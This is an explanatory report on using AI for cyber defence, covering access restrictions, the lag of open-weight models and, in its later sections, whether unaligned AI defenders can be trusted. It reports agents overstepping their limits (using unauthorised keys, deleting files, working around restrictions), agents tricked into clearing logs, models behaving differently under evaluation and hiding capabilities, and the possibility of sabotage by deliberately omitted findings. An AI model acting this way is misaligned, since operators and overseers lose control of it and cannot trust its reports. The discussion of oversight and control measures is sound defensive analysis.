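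A small action can also do serious harm when it is repeated. If an AI wrongly isolates one laptop, Calder loses an afternoon of one person's work, but if it makes the same mistake on 300 laptops within a minute, it stops the whole company from working. A sensible limit would be to let the AI isolate, say, five machines an hour before it needs approval to isolate more. That would matter a great deal for models as quick to act as the ones Barnes tested, although a fast-spreading attack could also require more isolations than the limit allows.

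The criteria measure the risk of automating an action. Calder still has to compare that with the risk of waiting. When the attacker starts encrypting files at half past three on the night of the break-in, cutting the connections between all of Calder's servers might do less harm than leaving them open. Calder's managers could decide what evidence would justify cutting them off beforehand, when they are awake and can ask the people who run the bookings.

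### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC is planning a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield, which would pair "red" agents that search for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against attacks as they happen. According to The Record, the agents would work across government networks and essential services such as energy, under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

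In May 2025, the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It now argues that attackers will soon be capable of "fully autonomous attacks operating across the complete intrusion lifecycle", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the system's agents would have to safely make significant changes to live systems and explain those changes. They would find and fix flaws automatically and share information about threats with agents in other organisations. Some agents would operate nationally and others under a single organisation, so they would need a secure way to cooperate. The system would also scan important parts of the British internet for weaknesses and block known malicious websites across the country.

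Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not. The NCSC has set no timetable for these plans. Testing will start with government and critical industries, and commercial versions may follow, so a company like Calder is unlikely to get help from Cyber Shield soon.

By the NCSC's criteria, the most ambitious functions are also among the riskiest to automate. Blocking a website nationally has the widest reach of any action discussed here. A block is easy to reverse, and useful if the site is malicious, but a mistaken one could cut every British customer off from a legitimate business at once.

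Security practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the idea but had doubts about putting it into practice. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old systems and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, however capable the agents were, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for them. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked who would deal with everything the agents found. This is a serious objection, because maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them under Project Glasswing.

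Michael Jepson, who runs security testing at CybaVerse, questioned whether Cyber Shield addresses the right problem. He said that organisations that are broken into today mostly fail at basics such as strong passwords and monitoring, and rarely face sophisticated AI attacks. His description fits most victims, but the basics also matter against AI attackers. Hugging Face, for example, concluded that its intruders had exploited familiar weaknesses that a capable person could also have found.

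## Who gets capable models, and when

Britain's planned defensive agents, like any AI defence, will depend on which models defenders can use and how long they have them before attackers get equally good ones. In 2026 the leading American developers tried to give defenders a head start. Their models have stayed roughly four to seven months ahead of those that anyone can download. That lead can be long enough for organisations that patch promptly, but not for those that take a year to patch.

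### The head-start strategy

A developer can give a strong model to selected defenders first, let them fix what it finds, and release it widely later. Suppose a new model can find fifty flaws in Calder Freight's booking software. If the software's maker and the attackers get the model on the same day, they race to find each one. If the maker gets it five months earlier and fixes forty-five, attackers who later use the same model will find only five that still work on an up-to-date server. But the next model will find flaws that this one missed, so the maker needs a new head start each time.

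Anthropic said Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that getting advanced capabilities to defenders first was among the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

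### From fifty organisations to a vetting programme

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It named eleven outside launch partners, all American. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

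Most of the partners make software or security products that many organisations use. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, Calder benefits as soon as it installs the update, without having used the model. But no partner was looking for Calder's badly protected passwords or unnecessary connections between servers. Companies with unusual or old software also got less help, because the makers of that software were less likely to be partners.

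In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to its Claude Mythos preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic also introduced Mythos 5, an improved model for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version that blocked most work useful for hacking.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any foreign person, including those working in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order reportedly came after someone found a way round the models' guardrails. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

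Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Because of the restriction, the defenders Mythos was meant to help went without it for those two weeks, while attackers could still use any other tools they had.

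Access has widened since. From 21 August, Anthropic's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The following month, it gave verified security teams in American government bodies access to a newer model, Mythos 5.2 (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

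OpenAI restricted access to its models less tightly. That same spring, it publicly released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, with guardrails in place. Glasswing's head start over attackers who could get past those guardrails therefore lasted only weeks. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that makes its public models' security abilities available to trusted specialists.

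### How far behind the open models are

Guardrails matter much less once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove its refusals and run it unobserved, and the developer cannot recall it. Defenders therefore need to know how soon an open-weight model will match the best closed ones.

In its first estimate, published in July 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI trusted the narrow tasks more because it had far fewer networks to test on.

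Later that month, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier, so its lag on that test was close to AISI's estimate.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code and awards credit for each stage towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code they like, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The agencies called the assessment preliminary, partly because their overall score for Kimi K3 relied on this one benchmark. They had switched off the American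 models' guardrails, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three newer and better-protected networks. AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring, but Kimi K3.1 Pro largely did so within seven months.

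Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separately estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of security tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, narrow tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, narrow tasks | 4 months | AISI |
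| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models, index of tests | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, simulated networks | 4–5 months to launch, about 5 to weights | AISI |

A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the closed models' advantage in task length is

*2^(lag / 4.7)*

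which gives a factor of about 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. When the best closed model can reliably complete tasks that take an expert an hour, the best open one can manage tasks of roughly 21 to 33 minutes. The older lag of six to ten months gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, so open models have come closer in ability as well as in time. These figures describe a steady trend, and the gap can be much wider just after a sudden jump like the one in April.

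The best closed models are again ahead of open-weight ones. Two OpenAI models have taken over Zero Energy, the network that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to take over. But according to Martin, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

### Whether the lead is long enough to patch

Four months is about 122 days, and seven months about 213. Suppose the maker of the booking software finds a flaw 60 days after getting a new model and releases a patch two weeks later, on day 74. Customers are safe from that flaw once they install the patch:

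| Time to install the patch | Protected from | Against a 4-month lead | Against a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 81 | 41 days early | 132 days early |
| 43 days, the median in Verizon's data | Day 117 | 5 days early | 96 days early |
| 471 days, the average for hospitals | Day 545 | 423 days late | 332 days late |

If the maker takes 100 days to find the flaw, the customer in the middle row isn't protected until day 157, after a four-month lead would have ended. Verizon's 43-day figure is probably optimistic too. The patch also gives attackers clues about the flaw, so they may be able to exploit it with a weaker model before open models catch up.

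Glasswing's record is mixed. Large software makers could send fixes straight to users, but by 2 November, 209 days after the project began, open-source maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. Defenders' head start ran out before fixes were ready for much of the open-source software that Anthropic searched.

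Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced free regular scans for open-source projects, and said it would provide engineers and models to help protect power grids, water systems and transport. Extra help is sensible there because such organisations are short of security staff. A longer lead would do less for the slowest organisations, since a hospital that takes 471 days to patch would need a lead of well over a year.

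### Guardrails and verified access

Guardrails control what people can do with a model rather than who can use it. Anthropic's public models block most security work. For a criminal who can't get past those blocks, an open-weight model may already be the best one available, even though closed models score higher when tested without guardrails. That may help explain why attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models.

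Guardrails do not stop everyone. Criminals have carried out large thefts with Claude, and the US government reportedly acted in June because someone had found a way round the guardrails. Guardrails also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate an intrusion. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce how often its models wrongly block ordinary secure-coding requests.

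Verified access is the usual answer to this problem. A security team proves who it is and what it works on, and the developer relaxes the guardrails for it. This helps organisations that plan ahead, but a company that first applies during a break-in will probably get its answer too late, and Calder, with one analyst, may never apply. Each new user also adds some risk, because a spy might set up a plausible security firm or steal a verified user's login. If a programme admitted 10,000 people and one in a thousand misused their access, ten people would be misusing a model with fewer guardrails.

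A developer can lower that risk by giving users only the model's results. When a company scans its code with Mythos 5, it gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot tell the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security suppliers to put the model into their products in the same way. This could suit Calder better than verified access, because its supplier would do the paperwork and Calder would receive better alerts or patches. A thief could still use a list of flaws, so the developer has to check that customers own the code they submit. That is difficult with open-source software, because anyone can copy it.

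Some requests may be too dangerous even for verified users. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

Open-weight developers have fewer options. AISI easily got round the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tests. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to weaken the model's hacking skills before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it. The published model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Either the reduction was small, or taking over a network depends more on persistence and stolen passwords than on writing new exploits.

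### How long restrictions can hold

The National Academies think that restricting access to models and exports of training hardware may give defenders more time. They doubt that these restrictions can be comprehensive or lasting, because capable models spread in several ways, including open-weight releases at home and abroad. They conclude that long-term security will depend more on making systems resilient than on restricting models.

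Competitors can also catch up by distilling restricted models, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This can pass on the stronger model's skills without its guardrails. Meserole warns that foreign developers are doing this on an industrial scale, against the terms of service. His organisation's members have a commercial interest in stopping them, but the concern is reasonable. Guardrails may also limit distillation, since a competitor cannot copy answers that a model refuses to give. The Decoder raised this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits, though Moonshot may simply have trained it less on that skill.

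Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with American attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls had largely collapsed by 2000, because people could copy the software and publish the mathematics. The comparison fits models whose weights are already public, because people can copy them too, but it fits new models less well. Training a new model takes enormous computing power, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing used for frontier AI, so restrictions can still delay its development.

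The strongest objection to restricting access concerns countries without a frontier developer. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Mythos and Fable in June without warning, and the US government had published no criteria for its decision. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence, and that a country that loses it may face attackers with better tools than its own. They accept that this is mostly a future danger, because basic security failures still cause most break-ins. Among other measures, they recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

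### The case for open models

Advocates of open models go further and say the danger of releasing them has been exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been public for over a month with little sign of unusual harm. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI had similarly pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe.

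Neither case shows what an open release in April would have done. GPT-5.5 had guardrails. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to fix flaws, so that head start may be why no disaster followed. Barry's estimate also suggests that GLM-5.3 may have been slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. And a month is a short time to look for harm, because victims often discover or disclose break-ins much later.

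Lambert became less sure within weeks, after a run of serious flaws and reported hacks that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, though he points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site.

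Open models have advantages for defenders. An organisation that runs one on its own machines keeps its data private, as Hugging Face did, and no supplier or government can switch the model off. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI paid about $6 per task with GLM-5.2 and about $15 with Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that whoever runs the model must control who uses it and monitor what it does.

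Small companies would find it hard to run an open model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a haulier's servers are likely to have. Calder would have to rent the model from a hosting company or rely on a security supplier, much as it would with a closed model. Open release therefore helps Calder mainly by giving suppliers more models to choose from and pushing down prices. The direct benefits go to organisations with their own engineers, such as Hugging Face, and to governments that want a model nobody else can withdraw.

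These benefits have to be weighed against the risk of publishing too early, because a developer cannot take back published weights. If it instead restricts a model too tightly, it can admit more people the next month, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. The permanence of publication is a good reason to delay releasing a model that is far ahead of the others, but a much weaker reason to keep a model from defenders when attackers can already download one that is as capable.

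Countries that rely on open models as a fallback could also lose access to new ones. Most of the best open models come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Copies already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind the attackers' models over time.

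## Whether AI defenders can be relied on if they may be unaligned

An organisation that can get a capable model still has to decide how much of its network to let the model control. The last premise in the case for AI defence is that defenders can trust AI with the job. But much of the alarm in 2026 was about AI systems doing things nobody intended. If that is the danger, giving AI wide authority over networks may increase it.

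Whether an AI defender that may be unaligned is worth using depends on how much damage it could do. Suppose Calder Freight has a 10 per cent chance each year of a break-in costing $500,000, and an AI defender with control of every machine, including the backups, cuts the chance to 4 per cent. The expected loss from break-ins falls from $50,000 a year to $20,000. But with that much control, the defender could do more harm than most intruders. If its failure would cost Calder $3 million, a 1 per cent chance of failure each year would add $30,000 to the expected annual loss, cancelling the saving.

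A defender that can only disconnect laptops would prevent fewer break-ins, but its failure might cost only $50,000. If the chance of failure is still 1 per cent a year, this adds $500 to the expected annual loss. The objection is therefore much stronger against some uses of AI than others.

### Errors, manipulation and unintended aims

Suppose Calder's AI defender switches off the monitoring on the booking server an hour before a break-in. The defender may have made an error, such as mistaking the monitoring software for malware. An attacker may have manipulated it. Or it may be unaligned, meaning it was pursuing an aim its developers and users did not intend. Calder would see the same event in each case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

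Errors are the easiest to measure. If Calder tests the defender on 1,000 realistic alerts and it gets ten wrong, it will probably get about 1 per cent wrong in use.

Such a test is a poor guide to how well an AI defender resists manipulation, because an attacker looks for one input that works and keeps using it. The National Academies warn that adversaries could exploit automated security decisions, and that the effects can spread through an agent's later steps. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies gives the example of a company that lets an agent install updates on every machine. An employee outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a patch and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete logs even though the employee does not.

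An ordinary instruction can lead an agent to pursue unintended aims, even if it has no hidden ambitions. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also write that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have given false information or concealed what they can do. Good test results are weaker evidence that such systems can be relied on.

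| Failure | What testing can show | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The likely error rate, if the tests resemble the real network | A better model, review by people, few permissions |
| Manipulation | Resistance to the tricks that testers thought of | Ignoring instructions from untrusted sources, few permissions |
| Unintended aims | Only part of the risk, since behaviour may change outside the test | Checks that do not depend on the model, few permissions |

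Limiting permissions reduces the damage in every row, even if Calder never finds out what went wrong. A better model mainly reduces errors. It may also be harder to fool, but if it is unaligned, its extra ability makes it more dangerous.

### Unintended actions by models in 2026

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most needed only basic methods. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* (2026) describes a government-backed assessment that July. Across ten test runs, researchers found 19 cases of agents acting on their own in ways that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source project, and the researchers found no sign of harm.

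In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Similar behaviour has turned up outside tests of hacking ability, where nobody had told the models to attack anything. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's experience of giving AI agents difficult jobs. To succeed, the agents sometimes used access keys they shouldn't have, changed settings, deleted files or crossed security boundaries. The researcher thinks this happens more often for him because he gives agents very large tasks and leaves them alone for a long time. Many companies would want to use an AI defender in much the same way.

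These cases are good evidence that current models from more than one developer sometimes overstep limits to finish a task. They are much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, or that a model told to protect a network would work against it. In the best-documented case, the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents were trying to do well on their test. However, a defender that oversteps its limits would already have access inside the network, which the models in these tests had to obtain for themselves.

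These incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defenders either. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's review of its test runs, which found that a model had compromised a real organisation about once in 47,000 runs. If a defender did something equally serious once in 47,000 alerts, Calder, which has 10,000 alerts a year, could expect one such failure about every five years. Ten thousand companies like Calder would together have more than 2,000 a year. The real rate for defensive work could be far lower or higher, but a failure too rare for one company to find in testing could still happen often across an industry.

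### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an optimistic answer to this problem in a January 2024 interview with TIME. If people build badly behaved AIs, by accident or on purpose, he expects "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He was defending the open release of models, which he thought would speed up progress and keep the "bad guys" behind.

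LeCun's answer assumes that the good side has the more capable AI and that this AI does what its owners want. Closed models are ahead of open ones, which gives the first assumption some support, at least against criminals who depend on downloaded models. The first assumption fails when the unaligned system is one of the most capable. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate them was probably weaker.

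On the second assumption, LeCun argues that people will set AI's goals, and that humans have an urge to dominate because they evolved as a social species, not because they are intelligent. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that any clever machine will want power, but it does not address the agent that switches off updates to avoid restarts, because people set that agent's goal too.

LeCun also thought there would be plenty of time. He said that language models could not plan anything beyond what they had been trained on, and that building safe and powerful systems would be a long process. Just over two years later, a language model completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's test networks.

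In *Munk AI debate* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces much of his disagreement with LeCun to the second assumption. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, but Byrnes thinks the same design would produce AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. If nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is reliably good, defenders have no good AIs to use against the bad ones.

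Byrnes also compares the dispute to the risk of fire in a city. Fires rarely spread because fire chiefs treat them as a serious danger, which an outsider may overlook when saying, correctly, that they rarely spread. Similarly, LeCun could be right that good AI will win but wrong to find this reassuring, because that outcome would depend on people doing the work that worried researchers are asking for. However, Byrnes is discussing AI that matches people's general abilities, and Calder does not need AI that capable to sort its alerts.

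Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts more of LeCun's view. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs would help against a rogue AI of similar ability, but they would have to be safe first. He worries most about a sudden advance that gives one developer a system far ahead of the others, because the other AIs could then do little to stop it if it went wrong.

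A year later, Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, added that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AI will behave well, and that a few rogue AIs might defeat a majority of good ones by choosing a kind of attack that is hard to defend against. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once. The argument is weaker for computer networks, where the victim can usually rebuild from backups, but it is still a reason to keep those backups out of the AI's reach.

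### Testing the police analogy

LeCun's interviewer at TIME objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though only the police may legally use force. But police can call for reinforcements and arrest people, so they don't depend on being cleverer or better armed than each criminal. Calder's defender can only shut an intruder out, which leaves the attacker free to try the next company.

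*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a defensive AI also has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, while an attacking AI can spread to hacked servers and use stolen money to hire people. The essay compares several legal forms that a defensive AI could take. As a private security firm, it could protect its clients' systems but do little elsewhere. As a police force, it could act more widely, but only inside one country and after somebody had broken the law. As an army or a secret service, it could act abroad, but might start a conflict. Alignment matters more as the AI's power increases, so the defenders best able to stop a rogue AI would also be the most dangerous if they were unaligned.

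Operating legally also gives defenders advantages, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. The law hardly restricts what Calder does on its own network, where it may disconnect any machine or lock any account it owns. The legal handicap matters much more when defenders are trying to stop an AI that has already spread to other people's servers.

Calder's own restrictions are a bigger handicap. Suppose an attacker's agents take over a server every five minutes, and Calder's defender isolates each one immediately but may isolate only five an hour without approval. The defender reaches its limit after 25 minutes. If Calder then needs an hour to find a manager, the attacker takes about a dozen more servers. If someone on call answers within ten minutes, the attacker takes two or three. Calder could also set a fixed rule that cuts the connections between all its servers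 when the defender reaches its limit. So a restrained defender can lose to an unrestrained attacker, but how badly depends partly on what people have prepared.

The police analogy also supports restrictions, because democracies do not rely on police officers meaning well. Officers often need a warrant to search a house, and they have to keep records. Courts can overrule them, and other officers can arrest them. An AI that controlled a whole network and that nobody could overrule would have more freedom than the police do.

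### Using AI before anyone can fully trust it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks people should not wait for fully aligned AI before using it for protection. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he describes two feedback loops. In one, AI can speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI can help people make stronger AI safe, which then gives them safe access to more capable help. He wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop or slow it down. Better computer security is part of this effort because it would make it harder for an unaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere or break into other machines.

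Carlsmith quotes critics who call this an "ordering error", since people would first need aligned AI to get the help safely. He replies that there may be a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but, given the restrictions on it, could not overpower humanity even if it tried. After that, people would depend on AI choosing not to overpower them. Carlsmith is unsure whether this period will occur or last long enough to be useful.

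A company faces a smaller version of this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network every time, effectively starting from a foothold. If Calder installed such a model as its defender, it would give the model a foothold in a much weaker network. AISI had told the model to attack, so the result is no reason to expect a defender to do the same. But if a defender did try to exceed its permissions, those permissions might not stop it, so the strongest models may already be too capable for Calder to use safely as defenders.

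Carlsmith takes three objections to his strategy most seriously: people may be unable to judge whether AI has done safety work well, unaligned AI may sabotage that work while doing other jobs properly, and any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Sabotage would be especially hard to recognise in security. If an AI reports 95 of the 100 flaws in Calder's booking software, nobody can easily tell whether it overlooked the other five or deliberately left them out.

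Still, the charge of an ordering error seems too strong for much of today's security work. Because software makers could check the results, they have been able to use AI to find and fix thousands of flaws without first proving that it was aligned.

### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio would avoid some of these dangers by building AI that does not act at all. His 2023 FAQ describes a system with no goals or plans in the world, meant only to give answers whose probabilities fit the evidence. By April 2025, he was calling this idea Scientist AI, and his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* presents it as a possible path towards safe agents. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to do harm, so that ordinary software can block the action if the risk is too high.

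Such a system would suit triage. It would estimate the probability that an alert is real, and a fixed rule would isolate the machine if that probability was high enough. The threshold would be lower for a laptop than for the booking server. The AI would not act on the network itself, so it could not switch anything off in pursuit of some plan.

It could still be wrong, and an attacker could plant misleading evidence for it to read. Bengio also points out that someone can easily turn an answering system into an agent by adding a program that prompts it for actions and carries them out, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023. Calder's fixed rule is also a program of this kind, although the worst it can do is isolate too many or too few machines.

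Bengio wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to build such a system reliably. Calder could get part of the benefit today by using an ordinary language model without tools. The model could not act, but Calder would have no guarantee that its answers were honest.

### When adding AI makes sense

Using AI to defend against dangerous AI makes sense when defenders don't have to rely on the AI's good intentions. This is clearest when they can check its work. If an AI writes a patch, an ordinary program can rerun the exploit and the software's tests. A mathematical proof is better still, because a small program can verify every step, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Carlsmith suggests that if AI could prove enough of the world's code secure, computer security in general might improve radically.

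A proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and an unaligned model could still write a patch that passes every test but adds a new flaw. There is no equivalent test for an AI defender's report that no intruder remains in the network.

Where people cannot check an AI defender's work, they can limit what it can do. Calder should judge an agent by the worst thing its permissions allow, because its usual behaviour may not continue. The NCSC's five criteria for automating an action help with this, but the reversibility criterion is met only if somebody other than the agent can reverse the action. An agent that controls the backups, or the system for reconnecting isolated machines, could make a reversible action permanent.

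A weaker model is sometimes the safer choice because it is less able to get round its restrictions, and an older one has a longer record to study. But a weaker model will also make more mistakes and may be easier to fool, so it makes sense for Calder to use one for routine jobs it already does well, such as summarising warnings. The strongest models would be more useful to the maker of Calder's booking software, which can run them on an isolated copy of its code and check every patch before release.

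### Safeguards that fail together

A company might add a second AI to make up for an unreliable one. The essay on the multipolar world compares layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in the next. The second AI helps only if it fails in different ways from the first.

Suppose each of two AI safeguards misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, which defeats both in 5 per cent of attacks. In the other 95 per cent, each independently misses about one attack in nineteen, so both miss about 0.3 per cent of those. Overall, both safeguards miss just over 5 per cent of attacks, about five times as many as if they failed independently.

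| Safeguards | Attacks that get past all of them, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One AI | 100 |
| Two AIs that fail independently | 10 |
| Two AIs, half of each one's misses shared | 53 |
| Three AIs with the same shared cause | 50 |
| Two AIs with a shared cause, plus an unrelated rule that misses 10% | 5 |

The third AI hardly helps, because no number of AIs with the same weakness can get the total number of missed attacks below 50. Adding a rule that doesn't share the weakness cuts the total to a tenth. Even a rule that missed half of all attacks would cut it from 53 to about 26, so a crude safeguard of a different kind is more valuable than another good AI of the same kind.

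These averages also overstate how well the defence works. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time, and then two AIs stop no more attacks than one.

The shared half in this example is an assumption, but shared failures might arise in several ways. Two security products from different suppliers may run on the same underlying model or read the same incomplete logs. Models trained on one another's answers could have inherited the same blind spots. People can share an AI's failures too. If Calder's analyst reads only the AI's summary of an alert, the analyst will also miss anything the summary leaves out.

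The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems. They also suggest requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions, and a person as well for the most serious ones. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they are copies of one model, since whatever misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

### Limited permissions and an off switch

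Official advice on AI agents mostly treats them as unreliable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should give an agent the least access it needs, for the shortest possible time. Before using it, they should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The NCSC says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

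The joint guidance adds more specific restrictions. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs. If an agent asks to delete records, the request should wait for a person's approval. People, rather than the agent, should decide beforehand which actions need approval.

In August 2026, after the summer's incidents, the NCSC also urged organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine reports. This is sensible advice for agents in general, but switching off a security agent may leave the network unguarded, so an attacker could gain by provoking it into behaving badly. The agencies' advice that an uncertain agent should stop and consult a person has the same weakness, because an attacker can create uncertainty. Calder would need fixed rules and a person on call to take over whenever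 its defender stops.

A person may also be too slow to use the switch if an agent quickly repeats a mistake across many machines. Such fast failures need automatic limits on the number of actions an agent can take, while people can use the switch for slower ones.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, that rules out most of what an AI defender would do, such as locking accounts on a live network. But the same governments tell organisations to use AI for defence, and the NCSC is building Cyber Shield. The two positions are compatible for now if agents only summarise reports, suggest actions and perhaps isolate laptops. They will be harder to reconcile if Cyber Shield's agents start changing live systems across the country.

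Restricting an AI defender does not stop an organisation from becoming more dependent on it. Carlsmith calls this "harmful delegation". Even if AI behaves as intended, people who hand work over to it may come to understand their systems less well and lose some of their control. After two years of relying on an AI defender, Calder's analyst may no longer know what normal network activity looks like. The analyst would then struggle to tell whether the defender was misbehaving, or to take over after someone switched it off. Calder could prevent this by running the network without the AI for a few days each year, though it would have to pay for extra staff time and accept slower defence on those days.
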